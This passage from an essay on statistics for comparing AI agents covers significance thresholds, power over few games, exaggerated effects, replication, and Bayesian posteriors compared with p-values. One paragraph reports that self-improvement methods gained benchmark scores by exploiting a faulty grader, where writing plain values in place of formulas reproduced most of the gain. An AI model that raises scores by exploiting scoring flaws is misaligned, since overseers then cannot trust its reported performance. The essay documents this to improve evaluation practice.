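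Daniël Lakens and 87 co-authors replied that this comparison has a p-value of 0.015, which is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. Their alternative was "justify your alpha", where alpha is the threshold. Their main message, according to the Leiden Psychology Blog's *Justify Your Alpha*, is that scientists should give reasons for their threshold and other statistical choices instead of replacing one arbitrary number with a lower one. *Redefine or Justify?*, a comment on the exchange, adds that Lakens and colleagues want researchers to do this before collecting data, and to stop using the term "statistically significant". McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, reject thresholds for scientific reporting entirely. They would treat the p-value as a continuous measure and weigh it alongside prior evidence, the quality of the data and the plausibility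 of the mechanism.

The stricter threshold would be hard to meet for anyone comparing agents over a few dozen games. A two-sided p-value of 0.005 or less takes 24 wins in 30 games, since 23 wins give 0.0052. An agent with a true win rate of 60 percent wins 24 or more in only 1.7 percent of 30-game matches. Chen and Xie's small networks, which played 12,800 games, could meet almost any threshold, but the language-model agent in AgenticSTS, with a median of 80 minutes per game, could not. A single threshold for both makes little sense, which favours Lakens and colleagues' approach for a developer who has to accept or reject a change. But a developer who is free to choose a threshold can also choose it after the games, so the developer has to record the choice before the first game.

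### Two results on either side of the line

If the agent had won one more game, the two-sided p-value would have dropped from 0.099 to 0.043. A table that stars significant results would then star an agent with 21 wins but not one with 20, even though a difference of one win is too small to show that either agent is stronger.

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, point out that even when two results are far apart in significance, chance could easily explain the difference between them. In a blog post with nearly the same title, Gelman gives the example of two experiments that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first has a p-value of 0.012, and the second estimate equals its standard error. But the difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10²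 + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only about one standard error from zero.

A claim that agent A is better than agent B needs its own test, even when only A's result against a baseline is significant. Suppose A beats the baseline in 21 of 30 games and B beats it in 17 of 30. The two-sided p-values are 0.043 and 0.58, so only A's result falls below 0.05. But comparing 21 wins with 17 directly gives a p-value of 0.28 even with the uncorrected chi-square test, the most lenient of the usual choices, which is little support for the claim that A is better than B.

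Two laboratories can reach contradictory verdicts even when they test the same agent. Suppose its true win rate is 60 percent, and each laboratory plays 30 games and applies a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. In 41 percent of cases only one laboratory will announce an improvement, and in 8.5 percent both will.

### The power of 30 games

The power of a test is the probability that it reaches its threshold when a real advantage of a given size exists. For 30 games, it can be calculated from the binomial formula. Most developers would consider a true win rate of 60 percent a solid improvement. An agent with that rate reaches the one-sided threshold of 20 wins with probability 0.29 and the two-sided threshold of 21 wins with probability 0.18. A one-sided test therefore misses this improvement in about seven matches out of ten, and a two-sided test misses it in more than eight.

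Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 percent. The number of games this takes follows from two requirements, if the bell curve stands in for the exact distribution. To be significant in a two-sided test, the observed share of wins must exceed 0.5 by 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.96 × 0.5/√n for equal players. And for a player with win rate θ to exceed that share 80 percent of the time, the share must lie 0.84 standard errors below θ, or 0.84 × √(θ(1 − θ))/√n. The gap between 0.5 and θ has to hold both distances, which gives

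n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(θ(1 − θ))) / (θ − 0.5)]²

For θ = 0.6 this is (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.1², or about 190 games. A one-sided test replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about 150. The exact binomial test needs a few more games in each case, because its real error rate is a little below 5 percent.

| True win rate | Chance of 20 or more wins in 30 | Chance of 21 or more wins in 30 | Games for 80% power, one-sided | Games for 80% power, two-sided |
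|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 620 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 150 | 190 |
| 67% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 54 | 69 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 23 | 29 |

Thirty games are enough to detect an agent that wins three games out of four. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of games needed, and detecting an improvement of a few percentage points takes hundreds or thousands. The threshold matters less than the size of the advantage. Tightening it from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number of games needed to detect a 60 percent win rate from about 190 to about 330.

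The two-arm design has less power. If the AgenticSTS skills really doubled the win rate from 30 to 60 percent, ten games per version would give a two-sided Fisher p-value of 0.05 or less in only 12 percent of experiments. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 42 games per version with the uncorrected chi-square test and closer to 50 with Fisher's. At 80 minutes a game, the 84 games needed for the chi-square test would take 112 hours. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the true gap is as large as the observed one.

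### Measurements on current agents

Two papers from 2026 worked out how many runs researchers need to compare agents on standard benchmarks. A run is one pass over a whole set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) studied coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It covered all twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

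The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the randomness to zero did not help. Two runs would begin with the same words, diverge at a trivial choice of phrase, and end with one agent solving the problem and the other failing. The standard deviation between runs had a median of 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a true improvement of 2 points with 80 percent power takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting one of 1 point takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts, per agent. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that many of the 2- or 3-point improvements that papers report from a single run may be noise.

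Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied methods that improve an agent automatically. A language model writes new prompts, skills or memories, the agent tries them on some tasks, and the method keeps whatever scores higher. The researchers completed 1,030 runs of this process across seven methods, six models and four benchmarks. Scores varied because a finished agent scored differently each time it was tested, and because the same method produced a different agent each time it was run. Only the first kind of variation affects a comparison of two finished agents, but both affect a comparison of two methods.

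They also collected 171 results from nine papers that introduced such methods. The new method beat its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 percentage points, and the middle half of the margins ran from 1.2 to 6.6 points. None of the results came with an error bar. Zeng and colleagues then calculated how many independent runs per method it would take to detect margins of these sizes with 80 percent power at the 0.05 level:

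| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Most of the papers appear to rest on one run. On Terminal-Bench, a single run of each of four methods identified the best one 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Part of the remedy is to test each finished agent more times, which takes fewer resources than producing new agents. With many tests per agent, the numbers in the middle column would fall to about 1, 5, 9 and 3.

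Each of these runs covers between 53 and 281 test tasks, so the number of runs can't be compared directly with the numbers of games in the table. A head-to-head match would need about 1,700 games to detect an advantage of 3.4 points.

### Exaggerated advantages and wrong signs

Low power also inflates the advantage seen in results that reach the threshold. Over 30 games, an agent needs at least 21 wins, or 70 percent, for a two-sided test to be significant in its favour. If its true win rate is 60 percent, every such result therefore shows an advantage of at least 20 points over 50 percent, when the real advantage is 10. The average among these results is 23 points.

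Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a Type M error, for magnitude, and they call a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S error, for sign. Both get worse as the true advantage shrinks:

| True win rate | Average observed share in significant wins | Exaggeration of the advantage | Significant results that favour the weaker player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 72% | 11 times | 26% |
| 55% | 72% | 4.5 times | 7% |
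| 60% | 73% | 2.3 times | 0.5% |
| 67% | 75% | 1.5 times | under 0.1% |

A two-sided test guards against wrong signs in the sense that fewer than 2.2 percent of all matches end in a significant win for the weaker player. But when the true advantage is tiny, significant wins for the stronger player are nearly as rare, so a reader who sees only significant results sees a mixture of the two. For someone reading published papers, the proportion of wrong signs among significant results is more useful than the proportion among all matches.

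Gelman's slides *Statistical challenges in estimating small effects* discuss a survey of 3,000 Americans that supposedly showed that good-looking parents have more daughters. The standard error was 4.3 percentage points, so an estimate had to be about 8.6 points or more to be significant. The reported effect was 10 to 100 times larger than other known effects on the sex ratio. With a sample that small, no significant estimate could have been close to a plausible value.

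The exaggeration comes from selective reporting. Over all matches, reported or not, the observed share of wins averages θ, the true win rate. If a developer would have reported the match whatever the score, a 20–10 result makes two thirds a fair estimate of θ. But if the developer reported it because it passed a one-sided test, which takes at least 20 wins, two thirds is the lowest share the developer could have reported, and θ is probably lower.

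Zeng and colleagues observed the same effect in automated improvement. In each round, the method accepted a change if it scored higher on a single test. After several rounds, the recorded scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested the same agents eight times per task, the changes since the start ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Some of the candidate skills really helped, but when two candidates were tested once each, the better one scored higher only 49.7 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

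Some of the gains in these papers were far too large to be luck, but the scoring was faulty. On SpreadsheetBench, the grading program read every formula as an empty cell, and adding one sentence that told the agent to write plain values instead reproduced most of the gain. Across the benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues repaired a flaw of this kind, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A significance test on the original scores would correctly have given a tiny p-value, because chance had not produced the gain. Passing a significance threshold rules out luck as an explanation, but it does not rule out a fault in the scoring.

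### Whether a repeat would succeed

When an agent wins 20 of 30 games, the one-sided p-value is 0.049. If the agent's true win rate is exactly two thirds, a second 30-game match has a 58 percent chance of giving a one-sided p-value below 0.05, much lower than the 95 percent a reader might expect.

Steven Goodman explained the general pattern in 1992. When a result lies exactly on the threshold and the true effect equals the observed one, about half of repeats succeed, because they are equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. A repeat of the 20–10 match is slightly more likely to succeed only because wins come in whole numbers and another score of exactly 20 would count as a success. The probability of exactly 20 wins is 0.15, and the probability of more than 20 is 0.43.

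The 0.58 is also correct only if the true win rate equals the rate observed in the first match. The probability of 20 or more wins in the next match is 0.54 when averaged over the posterior from a uniform prior, which allows for lower and higher rates. It is 0.29 if the true rate is 60 percent, and 0.049 if the players are equal, the same as it was for the first match. A repeat would therefore be more informative if it were longer than the original. Fifty-four games would give 80 percent power if the true rate is two thirds, and 150 games would do so if it is 60 percent.

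A second match that many people would call a failed replication does not necessarily count against the agent either. Suppose it ends 17–13, with a one-sided p-value of 0.29. The two matches together make 37 wins in 60 games. If the developer had planned both from the start, the combined p-value would be 0.046, slightly lower than after the first match alone.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of equality

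The 20–10 score, with a two-sided p-value of 0.099, does not support the claim, which some reports would make, that there was no difference between the agent and the baseline. The score is about four times as probable at a true win rate of 60 percent as at 50 percent, and it is more probable even at 80 percent than at 50 percent. Wasserstein and Lazar warn in their sixth principle that other hypotheses may fit the data as well as the null hypothesis or better.

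Suppose a reader learns only that a result was "not significant", without seeing the score. A 30-game match gives that result 95.7 percent of the time when the agents are equal, and 82.3 percent of the time when one has a 60 percent win rate. The result is therefore only 1.16 times as probable under equality, which makes it very weak evidence for equality. It would be much stronger evidence in a match with high power. If the only real alternative were a win rate of 75 percent, which gives a significant result in four out of five 30-game matches, a non-significant result would be nearly five times as probable under equality.

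Even a tied score is compatible with a sizeable real advantage. An agent with a true win rate of 60 percent has a 17.5 percent chance of winning 15 or fewer of 30 games, so a 15–15 score does not rule out that rate at the 5 percent level. Ruling it out would take a tied score over about 75 games. The AgenticSTS comparison is weaker still. If the skills really doubled the win rate, 88 percent of experiments of that size would still miss significance, so a nonsignificant result like the p-value of 0.37 was likely whether or not the skills work.

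Bjarnason and colleagues handled a result of this kind well. Their calculation of the number of runs needed assumes that scores follow a bell curve. They tested this assumption on each of their twelve groups of ten runs, and eleven groups showed no significant departure from the curve. They point out that a test on ten runs has little power to detect a departure, and they claim only that the bell curve is adequate for planning.

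## The posterior probability that the agent is better

A developer usually wants to know the probability that the agent is better, which Bayes' rule gives once a prior is chosen. With uniform priors, this probability is 0.965 for the 20–10 match and 0.90 for AgenticSTS, where Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.37. Both probabilities come from the same kind of counting as p-values, so we can see exactly how they are related to p-values.

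### The Beta posterior

For 20 wins and 10 losses, the likelihood is proportional to θ²⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰. A uniform prior is constant, so the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. Distributions of this shape are called Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

If the prior is Beta(a, b), the posterior after w wins and l losses is Beta(a + w, b + l), so the prior acts like a record of earlier games. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), a match of 20 wins and 10 losses gives Beta(21, 11). Its mean is 21/32, or 0.656, slightly closer to 0.5 than the observed share of two thirds.

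The probability of superiority is the share of this distribution that lies above 0.5, which is 0.9646. Under the same distribution, the win rate has a 0.894 probability of exceeding 55 percent and a 0.755 probability of exceeding 60 percent. The last figure is the relevant one for a developer who would adopt a new version only for a substantial improvement.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend this posterior for testing language models on small benchmarks. To compare two models, they draw a few thousand random values from each model's posterior and count how often one model's value is higher. With whole numbers of wins and a uniform prior, this probability can also be calculated exactly.

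### The link with the one-sided p-value

Suppose a computer draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and uses it as the agent's win rate θ. For each game it draws another, and the agent wins if that number is below θ. The win rate then has a uniform prior, and the agent wins each game with probability θ, as the binomial model requires. Thomas Bayes described much the same procedure in the eighteenth century, using balls thrown on a table.

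If the agent wins 20 of 30 games, 20 of the game numbers lie below θ and 10 lie above it. θ is then the 21st smallest of 31 random numbers, so Beta(21, 11) is the distribution of the 21st smallest of 31. That number is below 0.5 exactly when at least 21 of the 31 are below 0.5. Each of them has an even chance of being there, so the probability is the same as for 21 or more heads in 31 tosses of a fair coin:

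P(θ ≤ 0.5 | 20 wins, 10 losses) = 75,973,189 / 2³¹ = 0.0354

This is also the one-sided mid-p-value of the match. If the first 30 tosses give exactly 20 heads, the 31st brings the total to 21 half the time, so only half the probability of exactly 20 heads counts. The same argument works for any score, so with a uniform prior and a null value of 0.5, the posterior probability that the agent is no better equals the one-sided mid-p-value.

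The ordinary p-value of 0.0494 equals the posterior probability that θ is below 0.5 under a different prior, Beta(0, 1). The p-value is the probability of at least 20 heads in 30 fair tosses, which is also the probability that the 20th smallest of 30 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 is below 0.5. That number has a Beta(20, 11) distribution, which is the posterior from the Beta(0, 1) prior. The density of this prior is proportional to 1/θ, so it rises without limit near zero and its integral is infinite. Such a prior is called improper, but the posterior is a proper distribution once the agent has won a game.

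Anyone who reads 0.0494 as the probability that the agent is no better therefore implicitly assumes that the agent's win rate was probably near 0. The opposite prior, Beta(1, 0), favours win rates near 1 and gives 0.0214. The uniform prior gives 0.0354, exactly halfway between the two.

### Two unknown win rates

In AgenticSTS, both win rates are unknown. If each has its own uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(4, 8) for the version that won 3 of 10 games and Beta(7, 5) for the version with skills, which won 6 of 10. These are the distributions of the 4th smallest of 11 random numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the 7th smallest of another 11.

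The version with skills is the weaker one if its 7th smallest number is below the other version's 4th smallest. To find how often this happens, we can put all 22 numbers in order and look at the ten smallest. If seven or more of them belong to the version with skills, at most three belong to the other version, so the 7th smallest of the version with skills comes first. Otherwise, at least four belong to the other version, so its 4th smallest comes first.

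There are C(22, 10) = 646,646 ways to choose which ten numbers are the smallest, all equally likely. The number of ways in which exactly j of them belong to the version with skills is C(11, j) × C(11, 10 − j):

| Numbers from the version with skills | Ways |
|---|---|
| 7 | 54,450 |
| 8 | 9,075 |
| 9 | 605 |
| 10 | 11 |

These add up to 64,141, and 64,141 / 646,646 = 0.099. The probability that the skills help is therefore 0.901.

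Fisher's exact test uses the same counting. The value 0.099 is exactly the one-sided Fisher p-value for 7 wins in 11 games against 3 in 11. Those counts are the real result plus one win for the version with skills and one loss for the other.

In 1969, Altham worked out how the posterior probability relates to Fisher's p-value, including which priors make the two equal. For the real result, the version with skills, which scored higher, needs a Beta(0, 1) prior, and the other version needs a Beta(1, 0) prior. Their posteriors are then Beta(6, 5) and Beta(4, 7), the distributions of the 6th smallest of 10 uniform random numbers and the 4th smallest of another 10. The first is below the second when at least six of the nine smallest of all 20 numbers belong to the version with skills. That happens in 31,060 of 167,960 equally likely cases, so the posterior probability that the version with skills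 is worse is 0.185, the same as the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test.

These are strange priors. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, they amount to assuming perfect performance from one side and the worst possible from the other. They also favour whichever version went on to lose, so nobody could choose them before seeing the results. These objections are a Bayesian version of the complaint that Fisher's test is too cautious.

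### Why 0.90 and 0.37 describe the same games

Cheng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.37 for a comparison in which the skills are, with uniform priors, 90 percent likely to help. The gap looks less mysterious when it is crossed in steps:

| Calculation for 6 wins in 10 against 3 in 10 | Result |
|---|---|
| Fisher's test, two-sided | 0.370 |
| Fisher's test, one-sided | 0.185 |
| Boschloo's test, one-sided | 0.132 |
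| Posterior probability that the skills do not help, uniform priors | 0.099 |

The first step is the largest, and it is needed because the posterior probability concerns only one direction. The second step drops the condition that the two versions win exactly nine games in total. The last step replaces a p-value calculated for the least favourable common win rate with an average over a prior.

The division between the last two steps is partly a convention. By Altham's result, changing the prior alone takes 0.185 to 0.099, without any reference to the total.

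A probability of 0.90 is also weaker evidence than it may sound. The prior probability was 0.50, so the games have only raised the odds that the agent is better from 1:1 to 9:1.

### Casella and Berger's theorem

The link between posterior probabilities and one-sided p-values extends beyond win counts. Casella and Berger, in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (1987), proved a general result for a measurement x that equals an unknown quantity plus random error. The result applies when x is above zero and the null hypothesis is that the unknown quantity is zero or less.

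The theorem requires the distribution of the error to be symmetric about zero, and a larger measurement must always shift the evidence towards larger values of the unknown quantity. The bell curve meets both requirements. The prior must also be symmetric about zero and unimodal, meaning that it never rises as one moves away from zero. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis cannot fall below the one-sided p-value, and it approaches that value as the prior becomes wider and flatter.

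The proof uses the fact that every symmetric unimodal prior is a mixture of uniform priors on intervals from −k to k. A mixture can't give the null hypothesis a lower posterior probability than the lowest of its components does, so the proof only needs to consider the uniform priors. Widening the interval adds values in pairs, one positive and one negative. The farther the pair is from zero, the more strongly a positive measurement favours the positive value, so the probability of the null hypothesis keeps falling as the interval widens.

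Win counts do not satisfy the conditions exactly, but the same proof works for them with the mid-p-value in place of the p-value. After 20 wins and 10 losses, a win rate of 0.5 + k is ((0.5 + k)/(0.5 − k))¹⁰ times as likely as one of 0.5 − k. This ratio grows with k, so the uniform prior on the widest possible interval, 0 to 1, gives the lowest probability that the agent is no better, 0.0354. No prior that is symmetric about 0.5 and unimodal can therefore give more than a 0.965 probability that the agent is better after this result.

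The statisticians who commented on the paper disagreed about what the theorem showed. James Dickey took it as a point against p-values, since under reasonable priors the null hypothesis has a posterior probability higher than the p-value. Casella and Berger replied that the p-value lies on the edge of the range of Bayesian answers, so it need not overstate the evidence. John Pratt, who had written about the link in 1965, thought that a lower limit is not very informative because the true answer may be far above it. He thought it more important that the posterior probability is close to the p-value in most ordinary one-sided problems, unless the sample is small.

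A few dozen games is a small sample, and another commentator, Carl Morris, showed how much that can matter. In Morris's example, a candidate polls voters before an election. Earlier candidates of the same party always got between 40 and 60 percent of the vote, so Morris used a bell-shaped prior centred on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. Three possible polls have nearly the same one-sided p-value:

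| Voters in favour | p-value | Posterior probability that the candidate is not ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 0.021 | 0.204 |
| 115 of 200 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 0.021 | 0.024 |

The smallest poll is the weakest evidence, even though it has the highest share in favour, at 75 percent. A result that high is improbable whether true support is 50 or 55 percent, so it does little to distinguish the two. Morris concluded that a p-value is close to the posterior probability only when the test has good power against the values one realistically expects. A 30-game match has a power of only 0.29 against a true win rate of 60 percent, so it resembles the smallest poll more than the largest.

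### A test of direction

*History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* interprets the one-sided p-value as the approximate probability that the observed effect has the wrong sign, citing Casella and Berger and a later paper by Marsman and Wagenmakers, among others. On this reading, (1 − p)/p is roughly a Bayes factor that compares a positive effect with a negative one. It tests only the direction of the effect and can't show whether the effect is zero.

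For the match, the exact Bayes factor with a uniform prior is 0.9646/0.0354, or 27. This means the result is 27 times as probable if the agent is better than if it is worse, averaged over the win rates on each side of 0.5. The Bayes factor of 1.15 from the same match compared "the two differ" with "the two are exactly equal". The match is therefore good evidence about which player is stronger, assuming one of them is, but almost no evidence about whether they differ.

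The statistician Harold Jeffreys accepted tail areas as probabilities of a wrong sign, but only "provided that there is no question whether the difference is zero". All the calculations in this section depend on that condition, because they use a Beta prior, which gives exact equality a probability of zero. An observer who thinks the new version may play exactly like the old one needs a prior that gives equality a positive probability.

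### How much the prior matters

The usual default priors give nearly the same answer for the match. Jeffreys's name is attached to the prior Beta(½, ½), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1, although Howard notes that Jeffreys himself preferred the uniform prior when there was no information. Priors that concentrate around 0.5 change the answer much more:

| Prior | Central 95% of the prior | Posterior mean | Probability of superiority |
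|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) | 0.002 to 0.998 | 0.661 | 0.967 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.656 | 0.965 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.571 | 0.886 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.538 | 0.811 |
| Beta(200, 200) | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.512 | 0.685 |

The value in the first row is slightly above the ceiling of 0.965 because that row's prior has two peaks, at 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply to it.

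Beta(20, 20) is the belief an observer would hold after starting with a uniform prior and seeing the two players split 38 earlier games evenly. It is a moderately sceptical prior for a new version of an existing agent, since it still allows win rates of 35 or 65 percent. Even so, it more than triples the probability that the agent is no better, from 0.035 under the uniform prior to 0.114. Beta(200, 200) would suit a mature program whose new versions rarely gain more than a few percentage points, and for such a program 20 wins in 30 games are only weak evidence of improvement.

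A prior can also favor one outcome. Suppose a developer believes only one change in five makes the agent stronger, and has no opinion about the size of the gain or loss. The odds before the match are 1 to 4. Multiplying by the Bayes factor of 27 gives odds of 6.8 to 1, or a probability of 0.87.

Bowyer and colleagues defend uniform priors by arguing that the benchmark results alone should determine the error bars. An informative prior can make estimates more precise, but the information behind it is often unavailable or unreliable, and critics can call the choice arbitrary. This is a good reason to report a uniform-prior figure as a common reference point, but that doesn't make 0.965 the right degree of belief for someone who has watched fifty earlier versions fail to improve. That reader needs the win count to apply a different prior. A prior based on the records of many earlier agents is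 harder to call arbitrary.

### Priors for two versions of one agent

In a two-arm comparison, using separate uniform priors also means assuming that the two win rates are unrelated. If the developer learned that the baseline wins 30 percent of its games, these priors would imply a 70 percent chance that the new version is better, before it had played any games. If the baseline won 80 percent, the chance would be 20 percent. Most developers would expect a modified agent to perform about as well as the original.

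Howard made this argument using the example of English and Scottish cattle infected by a virus, and proposed priors that link the two rates. These priors use log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Given the log-odds of one rate, the log-odds of the other follow a bell curve centred on the same value with standard deviation σ. A smaller σ represents a stronger belief that the two rates are similar.

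Howard suggested σ = 1 as a standard choice. Under this prior, someone who learned that one version wins half its games would be 95 percent sure that the other wins between 12 and 88 percent of its games. This is a weak prior, but it has a visible effect on small samples. If one version wins all 3 of its games and the other wins none of its 3, the probability that the first is better is 0.986 under separate uniform priors and 0.905 under Howard's prior.

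For AgenticSTS, the standard prior lowers the probability that the skills help from 0.90 to about 0.85. Setting σ = ½ lowers it to about 0.75, while still allowing the second version to win anywhere from 27 to 73 percent of its games if the first wins half. A link of that strength between the two win rates seems reasonable, since the versions use the same language model in the same game and differ only in their prompts.

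The general level of the priors matters less. Slay the Spire 2 is a hard game. Cheng and colleagues cite a human win rate of 16 percent at the lowest difficulty and no wins for five language-model configurations on a public benchmark. An observer who knew this might give both versions a Beta(1, 4) prior, with a mean of 20 percent. The probability that the skills help would then be 0.88, close to the 0.90 from uniform priors.

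Howard found the same pattern in other data sets. Changing σ altered the answers considerably, but switching between the standard families of priors usually made little difference. The results also changed Howard's view of Fisher's test, which looks far too cautious compared with separate priors. Compared with linked priors, its p-values are about right, and for very small samples they may even be too low. An informative prior is therefore the cautious choice in this problem.

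Some models of game-playing agents instead link win rates through shared abilities. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, had language models play a simplified version of the party game Mafia, in which one player lies, another tries to expose the lie and a third decides whom to believe. They estimated each model's ability in each role from 14,000 games. A model's predicted win rate against every opponent depends on its skill at lying, so each game also helps estimate the win rates for other pairings.

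### Whether 0.965 is a p-value under another name

If a uniform prior makes the probability of superiority equal to one minus a mid-p-value, the Bayesian analysis may seem to add only a more attractive label. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* makes this point for normally distributed data, where a flat prior and a one-sided test "provide the same information". The label could even do harm, because readers take a probability of 0.965 at face value, while many have learned to be careful with p-values.

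Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, treats the equality as useful because it shows that a common mistake, reading a one-sided p-value as the probability of a wrong sign, makes sense if the prior is diffuse, which can be checked. Stephens uses the statistician Leonard Savage's definition of "diffuse", which requires that the prior vary by at most a few percent within five standard errors of the estimate and never be enormously higher outside that range.

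This assumption is hard to accept for a 30-game match. The observed share is 0.67 and its standard error is 0.086, so the range within five standard errors runs from 0.24 to above 1. A win rate of 95 percent against the baseline would have to be about as plausible under the prior as one of 55 percent. Few developers believe that about a modified version of their own agent. With 3,000 games, five standard errors would be only about 4 points on either side, and the assumption would be easy to accept.

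Stephens adds that people mostly use p-values when they suspect that the true effect is zero or close to it, and a diffuse prior is usually unsuitable in that situation. The objection is therefore right when someone reports 0.965 without considering the prior. That person has done the same arithmetic as a significance test but is making a stronger claim.

The objection is less convincing against Bayesian analysis in general. A developer can replace the uniform prior with Beta(20, 20) and get a posterior probability of 0.886, whereas a p-value cannot include that prior information. The posterior also gives the probability that the win rate exceeds 60 percent, which the p-value against 0.5 does not. The equality also holds only for particular designs. In the two-arm case, uniform priors give 0.099 where the one-sided Fisher test gives 0.185, and the equality also fails when the end of the match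 depends on the players' results.

In a rejoinder printed with Casella and Berger's paper, James Berger and Thomas Sellke argued that the agreement between one-sided p-values and posterior probabilities was another reason to abandon p-values. They reasoned that if a one-sided p-value is close to the posterior probability, but a p-value against an exact null hypothesis can be a tenth of the posterior probability or less, then users have no single way to interpret p-values.

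### Likelihood of superiority in chess

Chess programmers have argued about the same number for years under the name "likelihood of superiority", or LOS. They usually compute it from the wins W and losses L of a match between two engines, leaving out the draws:

LOS = Φ((W − L)/√(W + L))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For 20 wins and 10 losses, the posterior probability that the agent is better is Φ(10/√30) = Φ(1.83) = 0.966.

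The LOS is one minus an approximate one-sided p-value, because W − L has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(W + L) if the engines are equally strong. It also approximates the posterior probability of superiority, which is 0.965 with a uniform prior and 0.967 with a Beta(½, ½) prior.

Some developers compute the exact figure. In *Digging further into the Statistical Abyss* (2011), Rollason describes a small program for testing new versions of commercial games. For 7 wins and 3 losses, the program outputs 0.886719 as "the probability that A > B". This is exactly the posterior probability under a uniform prior, although Rollason does not mention a prior. The ordinary one-sided p-value for that score is 0.172, so subtracting it from one would have given 0.828.

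In the TalkChess thread *Likelihood Of Success (LOS) in the real world*, a contributor posting as Michel argued that Bayesian probabilities only express belief and are "suitable for reasoning but unsuitable for making precise scientific statements". Michel considered the LOS useful because, by a "fortunate accident", it nearly coincides with a p-value when the match length is fixed. Álvaro Begué, a mathematician, answered that anything that obeys the axioms of probability is a probability.

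Kai Laskos criticised the uniform prior on Bayesian grounds. Suppose one version of the chess engine Stockfish wins all ten games against another. The p-value is below 0.001, and the LOS is above 0.999. But Laskos put the probability that the winner is stronger at only about 60 percent under a realistic prior, because successive versions of Stockfish are so similar. With a Beta prior centred on 0.5, that result requires about 95 percent of the prior to lie between 47.5 and 52.5 percent, which is narrow but not absurd for small changes to a highly tuned program.

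Another of Laskos's examples shows the error of choosing a prior after seeing the data. A stranger offers a bet on a coin, and the coin comes up heads five times in a row. With a prior that strongly favours a fair coin, the probability that it is biased towards heads rises only from 50 to 55.3 percent. The player, now suspicious because of the run of heads, adopts a new prior that leans towards heads, applies it to the same five tosses and gets 98.9 percent. The second calculation counts the tosses twice, once in choosing the prior and once in updating it. The player may reasonably suspect a stranger who offers a bet, but should include that suspicion in the prior before the first toss.

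Begué generally favours Bayesian methods, but thought a good prior was too hard to find here and preferred to use the LOS as a frequentist test. Begué planned to fix the length of each match at 10,000 games and accept a change only if its LOS exceeded 0.995. A change that brings no improvement then passes at most 0.5 percent of the time. If 10 percent of changes pass, at most about one in twenty accepted changes is a false alarm. The developer can therefore estimate how many accepted changes are real improvements without a prior for any single match, but needs a record of many changes and far more than 30 games for each.

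## When the agent and the baseline may be equally strong

A developer who has reworded one line of a prompt, or added a memory module that the agent might never use, may suspect that the change has no effect. The priors in the previous section give that possibility zero probability. If the prior instead gives some probability to θ being exactly 0.5, the 20–10 match is almost no evidence of a difference.

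### A lump of prior probability on 0.5

A point null is a hypothesis that fixes θ at a single value. The conventional prior for testing one, which follows Harold Jeffreys, gives the null a probability of one half and spreads the other half over the remaining values. The simplest version spreads that second half uniformly over all win rates from 0 to 1.

Under this alternative, every score from 0 to 30 wins is equally probable, so 20 wins has a probability of 1/31, or 0.0323, compared with 0.0280 if the players are equal. The ratio of these probabilities, 1.15, is the Bayes factor in favor of a difference. The prior odds were even, so the posterior odds of a difference are 1.15 to 1, and the posterior probability of exact equality is 0.46.

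The remaining 0.54 consists of 0.52 for "the agent is better" and 0.02 for "the agent is worse". Their ratio is 27 to 1, as it was without the lump, but the probability that the agent is better has fallen from 0.965 to 0.52, with the same games and the same likelihood. An observer who starts with a different probability of equality also ends up close to it, moving from 20 percent to 18, or from 80 percent to 78.

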